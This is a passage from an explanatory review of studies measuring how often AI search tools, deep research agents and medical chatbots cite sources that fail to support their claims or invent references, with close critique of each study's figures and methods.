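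The results for individual products are best treated as rough, because some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3 per cent in the table of results but 40.3 per cent in the text. Perplexity's deep research answers had about six citations each, of which 58 per cent were accurate, so three or four statements per answer should have had a supporting source, or fewer if some statements had more than one accurate citation. But only 2.5 per cent of the relevant statements had a supporting source, which is about one statement in every six answers. Perhaps most of the accurate citations were on statements that the judge classed as irrelevant, but its instructions were to treat cited sentences as almost always relevant.

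### Correct and supported answers in Google's AI Overviews

Two tests in 2026 examined Google's AI Overviews. The AI company Oumi ran the first at the request of the *New York Times*, using SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the *Times* report, says the overviews were 85 per cent accurate in October 2025, when they used Google's Gemini 2 model for the most complex questions, and 91 per cent accurate in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3.

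Oumi also checked whether the cited sources supported the overviews. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) gives the results for the 1,609 Gemini 3 overviews that the company could assess.

| Result | Overviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 842 | 52% |
| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |

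An overview counted as correct if it answered the question correctly, but it counted as fully supported only if every claim in it had a source. The overviews rated correct but not fully supported therefore include those in which the answer had a good source and only a side detail lacked one. The test doesn't show how often the correct answer itself was unsupported.

Of the 4,876 claims in these overviews, 67 per cent were supported. The share of overviews with every claim supported could be much lower, because each overview contained about three claims. If each claim had an independent 67 per cent chance of being supported, only about 30 per cent of overviews would be fully supported.

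Oumi compared the two versions of Gemini on the 158 questions for which it had usable overviews from both. The share of answers that were correct rose from 89 to 94 per cent, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52 to 38 per cent. With so few questions, the rise could be due to chance, but the fall probably isn't. The newspaper reports that the share of correct answers with incomplete support rose from 37 to 56 per cent, but in Webb's breakdown those are percentages of all 158 answers. As shares of the correct answers, they are about 42 and 60 per cent.

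HallOumi++, a model made by Oumi, classified the claims as supported or unsupported. Oumi checked the model by hand on 25 correct overviews and reports no false positives and about 3 per cent false negatives, but this is a very small check, and the company sells tools for building such models. HallOumi++ compared each claim only with the passage that the link highlights and the page's title and address, so it would have counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence was elsewhere on the page.

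Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Wrong answers in the benchmark would affect the count of correct overviews, but not the judgements about whether the cited pages support them. The second objection is stronger, because most people don't ask Google for obscure facts chosen to be difficult.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used more typical searches. From 13 March to 21 April 2026, they entered 55,393 queries trending in the United States, about half of them on sport, and got 7,583 overviews. They used xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast to divide the overviews into claims and compare 98,020 of those claims with the text of the cited pages.

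| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Supported in less specific terms | 4.4% | The time at which the 2026 Oscars ceremony would end |
| Sources conflict | 1.4% | The release year of the film *Good Grief*, 2023 on one page and 2024 on another |
| A source contradicts the claim | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon, where the source describes a loop around it without entering orbit |
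| No cited page contains the claim | 7.0% | The ticket site AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival |

The last three rows add up to 11.0 per cent of claims, a third of Oumi's rate. Yet the share of overviews with no unsupported claim was 41.9 per cent, close to Oumi's 39 per cent. The overviews in this test had about 13 claims each instead of three, so each had many more chances to include an unsupported one.

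This test has the best human check of those described here. Two people independently reviewed 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 of each kind. They agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). After they settled their differences, Grok's verdict matched theirs in 98 cases and was too generous in the other two.

The rate of 11.0 per cent may still be too high. The researchers didn't download pages from social media and video sites, which supplied about 14 per cent of the links. If those pages supported every disputed claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3 per cent. Weather queries also inflated the rate, because the overviews took temperatures from Google's live data and the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

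Health claims were supported most often, at 94.8 per cent, but only 74 of the overviews were on that topic. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) focuses on AI Overviews for medical questions. Across all the topics, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found little relationship between the credibility of the cited sites and whether they supported the claims, so citing more reputable sites wouldn't be enough to prevent unsupported claims.

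### How a true statement gets a bad citation

The most common failure in the overviews was a claim that appeared on none of the cited pages. Such a claim can still be true. The model may have learned it in training, or taken it from a page that it retrieved but didn't cite. Webb notes that Google may give its model sources that it doesn't show users.

A citation can also fail because the model adds a detail. Suppose a page gives the year a museum opened, and the model writes the correct full date from its training data. The sentence is true, but the page supports only the year.

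Sometimes the tool finds a page that supports its statement but cites a different one. In GPT-5's search answers, about 41 per cent of the relevant statements had support somewhere in the list of sources. But when a listed source supported a statement, the answer cited it for that statement only 17.9 per cent of the time. Venkit and colleagues found the same fault in the ordinary search tools, which often cited an irrelevant source when another in their list would have supported the statement.

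A citation can also fully support a statement that is false. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota, in which he ranked himself first among technology journalists. A day later, Google listed him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and mentioned his victory, according to the Miami Herald reprint. The answer matched his post, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error.

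An AI search tool can find a good source and still give a wrong answer. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google answered that there was no record of his induction, but linked to the organisation's own site, which lists him.

### Invented links in deep research reports

A link to a page that never existed can't support a claim. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) measured, without an AI judge, how often this happens. Their software requested each address and, if the page didn't open, looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The researchers classed a dead link with a saved copy as stale and one without a copy as hallucinated, meaning that the page had probably never existed.

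They applied this to ten systems' answers to 100 research questions in English and Chinese. Most of the models date from 2025, and none from 2026.

| System | Links | Did not open | Probably invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
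| Four OpenAI models with search | 296 to 402 each | 5.4% to 8.8% | 5.4% to 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |

These counts add up to 23,269 links, though the abstract gives 53,090. The larger number may include links from some of the 13 systems that the researchers left out of the analysis.

The two deep research systems together invented 10.7 per cent of their links, compared with 4.8 per cent for the eight search systems. But Gemini supplied nearly three-quarters of the deep research links, so the combined figure mostly reflects Gemini's rate. OpenAI's deep research system invented a smaller share of its links than any of OpenAI's four search models. Rao and colleagues suggest that it may cite only pages it has visited, while a system that writes addresses after reading many pages may combine parts of several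 addresses into a new one. They couldn't check either explanation because the companies don't publish how their systems work.

The true rates could be higher or lower than those Rao and colleagues report, so it is doubtful that their figures are, as they say, conservative lower bounds. The archive doesn't hold every page that has ever existed, and a real page it missed counts as invented once it goes offline, which inflates the rates. Other choices lower them, such as leaving out addresses where the site refused access to the software.

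A system's citation accuracy also looks better than it is if researchers exclude invented links from the calculation. Venkit and colleagues excluded about 15 per cent of the addresses in their test because paywalls or missing pages made them impossible to retrieve.

### Unsupported citations in deep research reports

In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers tested 14 models on research questions that needed several sources. They ran each model inside their own deep research tool, so the results compare models and don't describe the deep research products that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell.

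They checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on the same subject as the claim, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. The table leaves out three open-weight models (ones anyone can download), which produced a cited report for at most 40 per cent of the questions.

| Model | Link opened | Page relevant | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
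| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

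The gap between the last two columns shows why these failures are hard to spot. GPT-5.4's links always opened and usually led to a page on the right subject, but fewer than half of its citations supported the claims attached to them.

Several features of the method probably make the last column look worse. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, even if it belonged only to the last one. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. For the relevance check, it received at most 5,000 characters of each page. If the same limit applied to the fact check, the judge would have missed any evidence beyond that point.

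An AI model judged the citations, and the researchers adjusted it after reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand. They do not report how often it agreed with people, so the number of rejected citations that a careful reader would have accepted is unknown. The number of questions is also unclear. The paper gives 130, but the share of questions for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of 1/30, such as 83.3 or 96.7 per cent, so each model may have answered only 30.

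Rao and colleagues cite two other tests of deep research. Citation accuracy ranged from 78 to 94 per cent on DRBench, and the best system on DRACO scored 65 per cent for citation quality.

### Why longer reports aren't better supported

Each citation has to support its own statement, and adding citations elsewhere in a report doesn't help it do so. Longer reports are also more likely to contain a bad citation. If 98 per cent of a tool's citations were sound and the errors were independent, an answer with ten citations would have an 82 per cent chance of containing no bad ones, and a report with 200 would have a 2 per cent chance.

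The same effect appears in GPT-5's results in *DeepTRACE*. A deep research report had about 198 citations, of which about 41 failed, while an answer from the search mode had about 14, of which about ten failed. The report had a much lower failure rate, but a reader who used all of it would encounter about four times as many bad citations.

The share of claims supported by their cited pages can also fall as a model searches more. Onweller and colleagues limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls, such as running a search or opening a page.

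| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every setting, more than 92 per cent of the links opened and led to a relevant page. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models could still find suitable sources but had trouble keeping track of which facts came from which one. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out that models allowed more searches make claims that are harder to support. A model that can search only twice may write a short report of simple facts, while one with 150 calls can add figures, dates and comparisons. Scoring the same claims at each setting would distinguish between the two explanations.

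Rao and colleagues also found that giving more links didn't lower the share that failed to open when three models answered 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. GPT-5.1 gave 46.4 links per question, of which 8.5 per cent didn't open. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 28.3, of which 9.4 per cent didn't open. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 10.7, of which 4.2 per cent didn't open, the lowest rate of the three.

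The number of links in a report is a poor guide to how well its sources support it, and more citations don't have to mean worse ones. In *DeepTRACE*, GPT-5's deep research mode gave the most citations and was also the most accurate.

### Models and products released in 2026

At least four of the models Onweller and colleagues tested came out in 2026, and they were not consistently better than the models they replaced. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7 percentage points higher than Sonnet 4.5 on support for facts, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points lower than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points lower than GPT-5.2. If each model answered only 30 questions, some of these differences could be due to chance, particularly because the citations within a report are not independent.

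The best evidence from 2026 on a product that the public uses is about AI Overviews. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery tested them in March and April, after the upgrade to Gemini 3, so their rate of 11 per cent describes a fairly recent version. No comparable figure exists for the earlier version, and Oumi's 158 questions are weak evidence that the upgrade made the cited pages less likely to support the claims.

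OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these tests. Their deep research products may do better or worse than the same models did in the PricewaterhouseCoopers tool, because the software around a model affects which pages it receives and how links are attached. In *DeepTRACE*, for example, GPT-5's citation accuracy was 31.4 per cent in one mode and 79.1 per cent in another.

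## Do the sources cited in medical answers support them?

Medical answers from AI systems often contain statements that their cited sources don't support. In the first large audit, which covered models from early 2024, nearly half the answers from the best system had at least one unsupported statement. In a test from September 2026, researchers gave 14 newer models the relevant clinical guidelines, and the models' quotations fully backed between 13 and 78 per cent of their claims.

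Checking medical citations takes clinical judgement, because a source can cover the right drug at the wrong dose, or the right treatment in the wrong patients. A reference with correct bibliographic details may still not support the claim, so *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* treats its rate of fully correct references as an upper limit on reliability. Doctors rely on these references, and those interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said that checking them gave a sense of security.

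### SourceCheckup

Kevin Wu and colleagues at Stanford University built SourceCheckup, software that tests whether the sources a model cites support its medical answers. They published the study in *Nature Communications* in 2025. The results below come from the earlier preprint, which they described in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024).

The software generated questions from Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate reference articles for doctors, and posts on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where the public asks doctors for advice. It asked a model each question and collected the answer with its sources. It then split the answer into individual statements and had GPT-4 compare each one with the sources. Five models answered 1,200 questions, which produced more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources.

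A statement counted as supported if at least one source in the same answer backed it up. This is more lenient than citation recall, because the supporting source could be attached to a different sentence. An answer counted as fully supported only if all its statements were supported.

GPT-4 with web search did best. Its links worked, but up to 30 per cent of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

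The other four models did worse, and many of their links did not work. As few as 10 per cent of answers from Google's Gemini Pro were fully supported. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites a finding that up to 90 per cent of medical answers lack full support, which matches Gemini Pro's result but would be far too high for GPT-4 with search. According to *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the published version of SourceCheckup found that at least half of the answers lacked full support.

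Doctors reviewed hundreds of the statements to check GPT-4, the automated judge. GPT-4 agreed with their consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. That is reassuring, but a judge could meet this standard and still be less accurate than the individual doctors. Suppose each doctor judges 85 per cent of cases correctly, their errors are independent, and their consensus is always right. Two doctors will then agree about 75 per cent of the time, while a judge that is right in only 80 per cent of cases will agree with the consensus 80 per cent of the time.

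### A source about the wrong defibrillator

In one answer, GPT-4 with search recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient in one direction. The source it cited mentioned only biphasic defibrillators, which send current both ways and use lower currents.

This citation would pass most quick checks because the source exists and is about defibrillators. It doesn't support the statement, though, because the source gives no dose for monophasic devices. The stated dose may still be right, but a doctor who opened the source couldn't confirm it, and one who missed the difference between devices might apply the dose to a biphasic one.

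A source can also contradict the statement it is cited for. The same model wrote that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all individuals and groups, and cited a study that concluded the opposite.

### Newer models with the guidelines in front of them

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models without requiring them to find sources. They used a language model to help write 222 questions that could all be answered from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Each model received the same guideline sections and had to follow every claim with a quotation copied from them. Software checked whether the quotations were accurate, and DeepSeek V4 Flash judged whether they supported every point of the claim.

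The table gives results for nine of the models, as shares of all their claims. For the last column, the same judge looked beyond the quotations for evidence in the sections the model had read.

| Model | Has an accurate quotation | Quotation fully supports claim | Supported by quotation or elsewhere in the sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
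| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 90.2% | 36.3% | 81.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Claude Opus 5 gave an accurate quotation for 645 claims. The quotations fully supported 244 of those claims, partly supported 399, and did not support the other two. None of the claims was contradicted. In one typical case, the model wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, from 12 weeks of pregnancy, to lower her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation gave the dose and the purpose but not the starting week.

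Longer sentences are harder to support in full, and the Claude models wrote more of them than GPT-5.4. The Claude models also scored lower on sentences of similar length, so length explains only part of the gap. Most models improved when Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for quotations covering every point, which suggests that the low scores result partly from how models choose quotations.

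The judge was fairly reliable. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing its verdicts, which matched their labels (kappas of 0.81 and 0.86) about as well as their labels matched each other (0.85).

The gap between the last two columns matters when comparing studies. The quotations alone support 37 per cent of Claude Opus 5's claims, while the full text of everything the model read supports 85 per cent.

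### Human-written guidelines on the same test

Few audits apply the same check to citations written by people. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) did so with a small model they trained to judge whether an article's title and abstract support a claim.

In one study, GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered 40 medical questions under seven sets of instructions for formatting the references. In five standard styles, such as Vancouver and APA, between 43 and 56 per cent of the references that matched a PubMed article supported no part of the claim they were cited for. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o.

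When the models were told to cite articles by PubMed number, every number led to an article, but 96 per cent of GPT-4o's citations and 86 per cent of GPT-5's didn't support the claim. PubMed numbers run in sequence, so a made-up one can easily belong to some article. For a claim about emollients (skin moisturisers), GPT-5 gave the number of an article on laparoscopic imaging.

Jin and colleagues then ran their judge on about 57,000 citations from clinical guidelines published between 2015 and 2025. It found at least partial support for 54 per cent of them. The other 46 per cent would have failed the test used on the AI answers, a failure rate close to GPT-5's. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so the full articles probably support many of the guideline citations that failed. The same must be true of some AI citations, so the failure rate of about one half is likely too high for both.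 GPT-5 is still less reliable than the guidelines, because its rate leaves out the many references that matched no article.

People also make serious errors. The judge marked about 5 per cent of the guideline citations as contradicting the statements they were cited to support. Two reviewers checked 100 of these and confirmed the contradiction in 32. In one, the guideline stated that leg exercises before knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the cited trial reported no lasting benefit over those weeks.

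### What kinds of source do medical answers cite?

A source can support a statement and still be a poor basis for a medical decision. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats the source's suitability as a separate question, which depends on the study's design, date and patients, and on the authority behind it.

In August 2025, Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy asked nine chatbots six common questions about surgery, with and without a request for references, and sorted the resulting 1,249 references by type (*Trust, truth and transparency*, 2026). *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* covers 3,081 links in Copilot's answers about dietary supplements. *Evaluating ChatGPT’s Utility in Biologic Therapy for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* covers 48 sources that ChatGPT-4o cited.

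The largest collection comes from SE Ranking, a search-optimisation company, whose study Deda (2026) presents in *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites*. The study used 50,807 German-language health queries, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Health AI Overviews Cite YouTube More Than Any Hospital Site*. The table's figure for the share of reliable sources comes from NDTV's *Google AI Overviews Prefer YouTube Over Medical Sites For Health Queries*.

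| System | Subject | Sources cited |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Research | Surgery | 51% journal articles |
| ChatGPT-5 Think | Surgery | 47% journal articles |
| ChatGPT-5 | Surgery | 54% health portals, news sites or blogs |
| ChatGPT-4o | Lupus | 60% academic, 33% commercial or social media |
| Copilot | Dietary supplements | 61% unregulated medical websites, such as blogs |
| Google's AI Overviews | German health searches | 34% reliable medical sources; YouTube the most cited site |

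The researchers classified sources differently, so the rows show wide variation but can't be ranked. The Copilot study, for instance, counted Wikipedia and supplement manufacturers' websites among the 27 per cent of links it classed as "verified". Google objected to the SE Ranking study, saying that credible doctors and health authorities also publish on YouTube and that results from Germany don't apply elsewhere (Patient Safety Learning, 2026).

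A product's settings can affect the quality of its sources as much as its maker does. Sidhu and colleagues rated each source's quality from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT-5 averaged 2.39 while its slower "Think" version averaged 4.49. (According to the abstract, Perplexity Research scored highest, at 4.08, but four others scored higher in the detailed results.) A product with a high score can still fabricate references. Grok 3's real sources averaged 4.28, but 34 per cent of its references were fabricated or irrelevant.

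In a test of weaker models, better sources went with better answers. Masanneck and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, asked three versions of Perplexity 130 questions based on American neurology guidelines. Neurologists graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. When the basic version cited a news site, blog or general health portal, its odds of a higher grade were half as large. Harder questions may lead to both poor sources and poor answers, so this doesn't prove that the sources caused the errors. But when the researchers restricted the search to two neurology websites, the share of correct answers rose from 60 to 78 per cent for the basic version and by about 8 points for the other two. Both sites belong to the body that wrote the guidelines, so the gain would probably be smaller on questions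 without an obvious source.

### Tools made for doctors

OpenEvidence searches only medical literature, and all 47 of its references in the hypospadias study were real. It is disputed whether its answers are better than those of general chatbots. In Masanneck and colleagues' test, 82 per cent of its answers were correct, about the same share as for Perplexity's two stronger versions, which search the open web.

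In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had doctors compare answers to 620 questions that other doctors had typed into OpenEvidence. The judges preferred OpenEvidence on every measure, including source quality and how easily they could verify the answer. Using questions from OpenEvidence's own users might have favoured it, but the result also held for 187 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's health benchmark. A study in *Nature Medicine* reached the opposite conclusion, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude ahead of both OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI tool. According to AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’*, OpenEvidence accused the researchers of bias and said the study had "irredeemable" flaws.

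These are comparisons of answers, so they don't measure how often OpenEvidence cites sources that don't support its answers. Its sources can also change. According to the paper *OpenEvidence*, the tool gave ten new references when asked the same question about cervical screening a month later.

### Realistic questions and correct statements

Both SourceCheckup and Zhang and colleagues used generated questions, which may not resemble what patients ask. This probably makes the models look better than they would in practice. In SourceCheckup, GPT-4 with search did worst on questions based on Reddit posts, which were closest to what patients ask, and its sources fully supported only 30 per cent of those answers. Zhang and colleagues chose questions whose answers were in the guidelines, and describe their test as close to a best case.

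A statement can be medically correct even if its cited source doesn't address it, so the rate of unsupported statements doesn't measure medical error. In a test of *Evidotes* (2026), a research prototype that adds evidence to health posts, an expert judged 69 of 70 claims accurate but found 43 of 50 directly supported by their individual quotations. A fully supported statement can also be wrong if the guideline it repeats is outdated.

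Whether a cited source supports a statement matters even when the statement is correct, because a doctor or patient who can't confirm it from the source has to trust the model or look elsewhere. Patients are less likely than doctors to know when to look elsewhere.

### Harm to patients

None of these studies measured whether unsupported citations harmed patients. The expert who reviewed *Evidotes* judged none of its claims potentially harmful, but that is an opinion about the text. Masanneck and colleagues' lowest grade covers both potentially harmful and very incomplete answers, so it can't be used to count the potentially harmful ones.

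The *Guardian* asked medical charities and health experts to review AI Overviews, and they considered some of the advice misleading or dangerous. Google then removed some of its health summaries, according to Search Engine Journal. The investigation found a risk to patients but did not trace any injury to a citation. Doing so would require knowing what a reader did after seeing the answer and whether a sound citation would have led them to act differently.

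## Why do the reported rates differ so much?

The published rates measure different things. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), the *Lancet* audit of biomedical papers, classed 4,046 of 97.1 million references as fabricated, or 0.004 per cent. In the test of 26 models without search, the worst model fabricated 98.4 per cent of its references. These rates differ mainly because the audit covered published papers and the test covered raw chatbot output. The topic and the definition of an error can each change a rate more than tenfold, and several other choices can double or halve it.

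### What researchers count and where they look

A single audit can produce different rates depending on whether it counts papers or references. In the *Lancet* audit, 0.11 per cent of the papers contained at least one fabricated reference, more than 25 times the share of references that were fabricated.

Xu and colleagues used the same software to check references from chatbots and in published papers. Of the references that 13 models gave them, 50.3 per cent were invalid. They also checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at eight leading conferences on AI and computer security. After reviewing the references the software flagged by hand, they confirmed that 739 were invalid, or 0.03 per cent, which makes the chatbot rate about 1,500 times as high.

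That doesn't mean authors and reviewers caught nearly all the bad references. Many of the papers came out before ChatGPT, and authors get most of their references elsewhere. In a survey of 94 researchers by the same team, 72.6 per cent of respondents relied on Google Scholar's "Cite" button for reference details. The rate of AI-fabricated references in published papers is

share of references taken from chatbots × share of those that are fabricated × share of the fabricated ones that survive checking

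If authors took 2 per cent of their references from a chatbot that fabricated 20 per cent of the references it gave, and caught half of the fabricated ones, 0.2 per cent of the references in their published papers would be fabricated. The rate in published papers can therefore be low even when the chatbot is very unreliable.

### The tool, the topic and the option to decline

Xu and colleagues found that search brought no consistent benefit, and they conclude that fabrication reflects a fundamental limit of the models' bibliographic knowledge. That conclusion is too strong, because the models may not have had working search tools.

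Tools built for literature searches show a clearer difference. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, ran 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, through an automated checker. It flagged seven as suspicious, but he found that all seven were real. Another 14 had minor errors in their details. The test was informal, and with no fabrications found in a sample of only 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

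Tay describes a design that several of these tools appear to share. The software labels each record it retrieves, and the model cites only the labels. The software then checks each label against the retrieved records and adds the reference itself, so the model never has to write a title. Many general search tools leave more of this work to the model. Rao and colleagues contrast tools like Elicit, which fabricate almost no references, with the systems in their own test, which invented 3 to 13 per cent of their links. Readers therefore can't infer much about a tool's likely error rate just from knowing that it had search on.

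Rates can vary as much by topic as by tool. With the same prompt and checker, DeepSeek's V3.1 had a rate of 2.6 per cent in computer vision and 52.5 per cent in a catch-all category for other computer science. Naser found an average of 26.6 per cent in AI and language technology and 50.1 per cent in structural engineering, where researchers publish mainly in subscription journals that leave fewer traces online. Linardon and colleagues similarly found a rate of 6 per cent for a familiar disorder and 29 per cent for a less familiar one. But the prompt can matter more than how familiar the topic is. All of Grok 4 Fast's references on AI were invalid, because the model had assembled most of them from parts of the example papers in Xu and colleagues' prompt.

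A newer version of a product can look much more accurate partly because it gives fewer references. In Naser's test, the fabrication rate fell from 45.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini. But GPT-5-mini gave only 3,555 references from the same prompts, compared with 7,824 from GPT-4o-mini, and it also gave fewer real ones (3,149 against 4,282). If it had given as many references as GPT-4o-mini, and the extra ones had been fabricated at the older model's rate, its rate would have been about 30 per cent.

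Refusals have a similar effect. Claude Opus 4.8's fabrication rate was 10.2 per cent across all its responses, including refusals, but 21.3 per cent across the references it gave.

### How strict the definition is

Researchers check different numbers of details, from three to more than seven according to Rao and Callison-Burch, and they differ on how flawed a reference must be to count as hallucinated. The table shows how much this cut-off affects Naser's overall rate. It gives the rate at the cut-off he used, a matching score of 80 out of 100, and at three lower ones, calculated from his results.

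| Counts as hallucinated if the score is below | Share of 69,557 references |
|---|---|
| 80 | 41.7% |
| 65 | 17.4% |
| 50 | 4.5% |
| 30 | 2.5% |

The 65-point cut-off probably comes closest to the true rate of fabrication. When Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, it found 71 were genuine. References that scored between 50 and 64 typically have garbled versions of real titles, and some researchers would call these references corrupted while others would call them fabricated.

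The cut-off also changes comparisons between models. GPT-4o-mini's rate is four times GPT-5-mini's at a cut-off of 80 points, but less than twice as high at 65 points (16.7 per cent against 9.3 per cent).

Using a looser cut-off doesn't reconcile Naser's results with Xu and colleagues'. It lowers DeepSeek-V3.1's rate to 14.0 per cent, close to the 14.2 per cent that Xu and colleagues found. But it also lowers Llama 4 Maverick's rate from 33.5 to 11.8 per cent, further from their 45.8 per cent.

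### Who or what does the judging

An automated judge's false alarms inflate the reported rate most when bad references are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90 per cent of bad references and wrongly flags 10 per cent of good ones. If half the references are bad, the reported rate will be 50 per cent, which is correct. If only 5 per cent are bad, the reported rate will be 14 per cent.

About 98 per cent of the chatbot references that Xu and colleagues' software rejected were invalid, but the researchers confirmed only 739 of the 2,530 references it flagged in published papers. The rest were 1,301 real publications and 490 websites or other non-academic sources. Sixteen research assistants needed about a month to check them all. Without that work, the reported rate would have been more than three times as high.

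Different software can also give very different rates for the same references. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five checking programs on 104 references, of which 33 were bad. The programs flagged between 38 and 77 references, so an audit using only one of them would have reported a rate between 37 and 74 per cent, compared with a true rate of 32 per cent. The program that came closest flagged 20 good references and missed 15 bad ones, but its rate was close to the true one because most of these errors cancelled out.

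Chatbots did worse when Xu and colleagues asked 13 of them to judge the validity of 100 references, half of them invalid. On average they were right 38 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Baidu's ERNIE rejected 94 of the references and ByteDance's model rejected 35. The invalid references had all passed peer review, so they may have been unusually convincing, and the models may again have lacked working search tools.

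Models have done better at comparing a claim with a source that they can read, at least where researchers measured it.

| What the model judged | Study | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in Google's AI Overviews | Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery | 98 of 100 verdicts |
| Medical claims against guideline quotations | Zhang and colleagues | Kappas of 0.81 and 0.86 |
| Statements by search and deep research tools | Venkit and colleagues | Correlation of 0.62 |
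| Claims in deep research reports | Onweller and colleagues | Not reported |

People don't agree perfectly either. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) reports an average kappa of 0.73 between people checking citations in medical papers. The three reviewers who validated the *Lancet* audit had a kappa of 0.71. Kappa excludes the agreement expected by chance, so the reviewers must have agreed more often than in about seven of every ten cases, which is how Topaz and colleagues explain the figure.

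The best automated judges of whether a source supports a claim agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Other automated judges may be less reliable, because agreement depends on the model, its instructions and the difficulty of the material.

### Two audits of PubMed Central, 27 times apart

Zhao and colleagues and the *Lancet* team both audited papers from PubMed Central, but their results look incompatible. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27 per cent of references in August 2025 were invented. Their sample has 19,245,787 references in 374,807 papers, or about 51.3 per paper, so the estimate implies

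0.0027 × 51.3 × 10,000 ≈ 1,390 invented references per 10,000 papers

The *Lancet* team found 51.3 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025, about 27 times fewer. (The appearance of 51.3 in both calculations is a coincidence.) The later date makes the gap harder to explain, since both teams found the rate was rising. The mix of papers is probably not the cause, because the *Lancet* team's papers had almost the same number of references, about 50.8 each.

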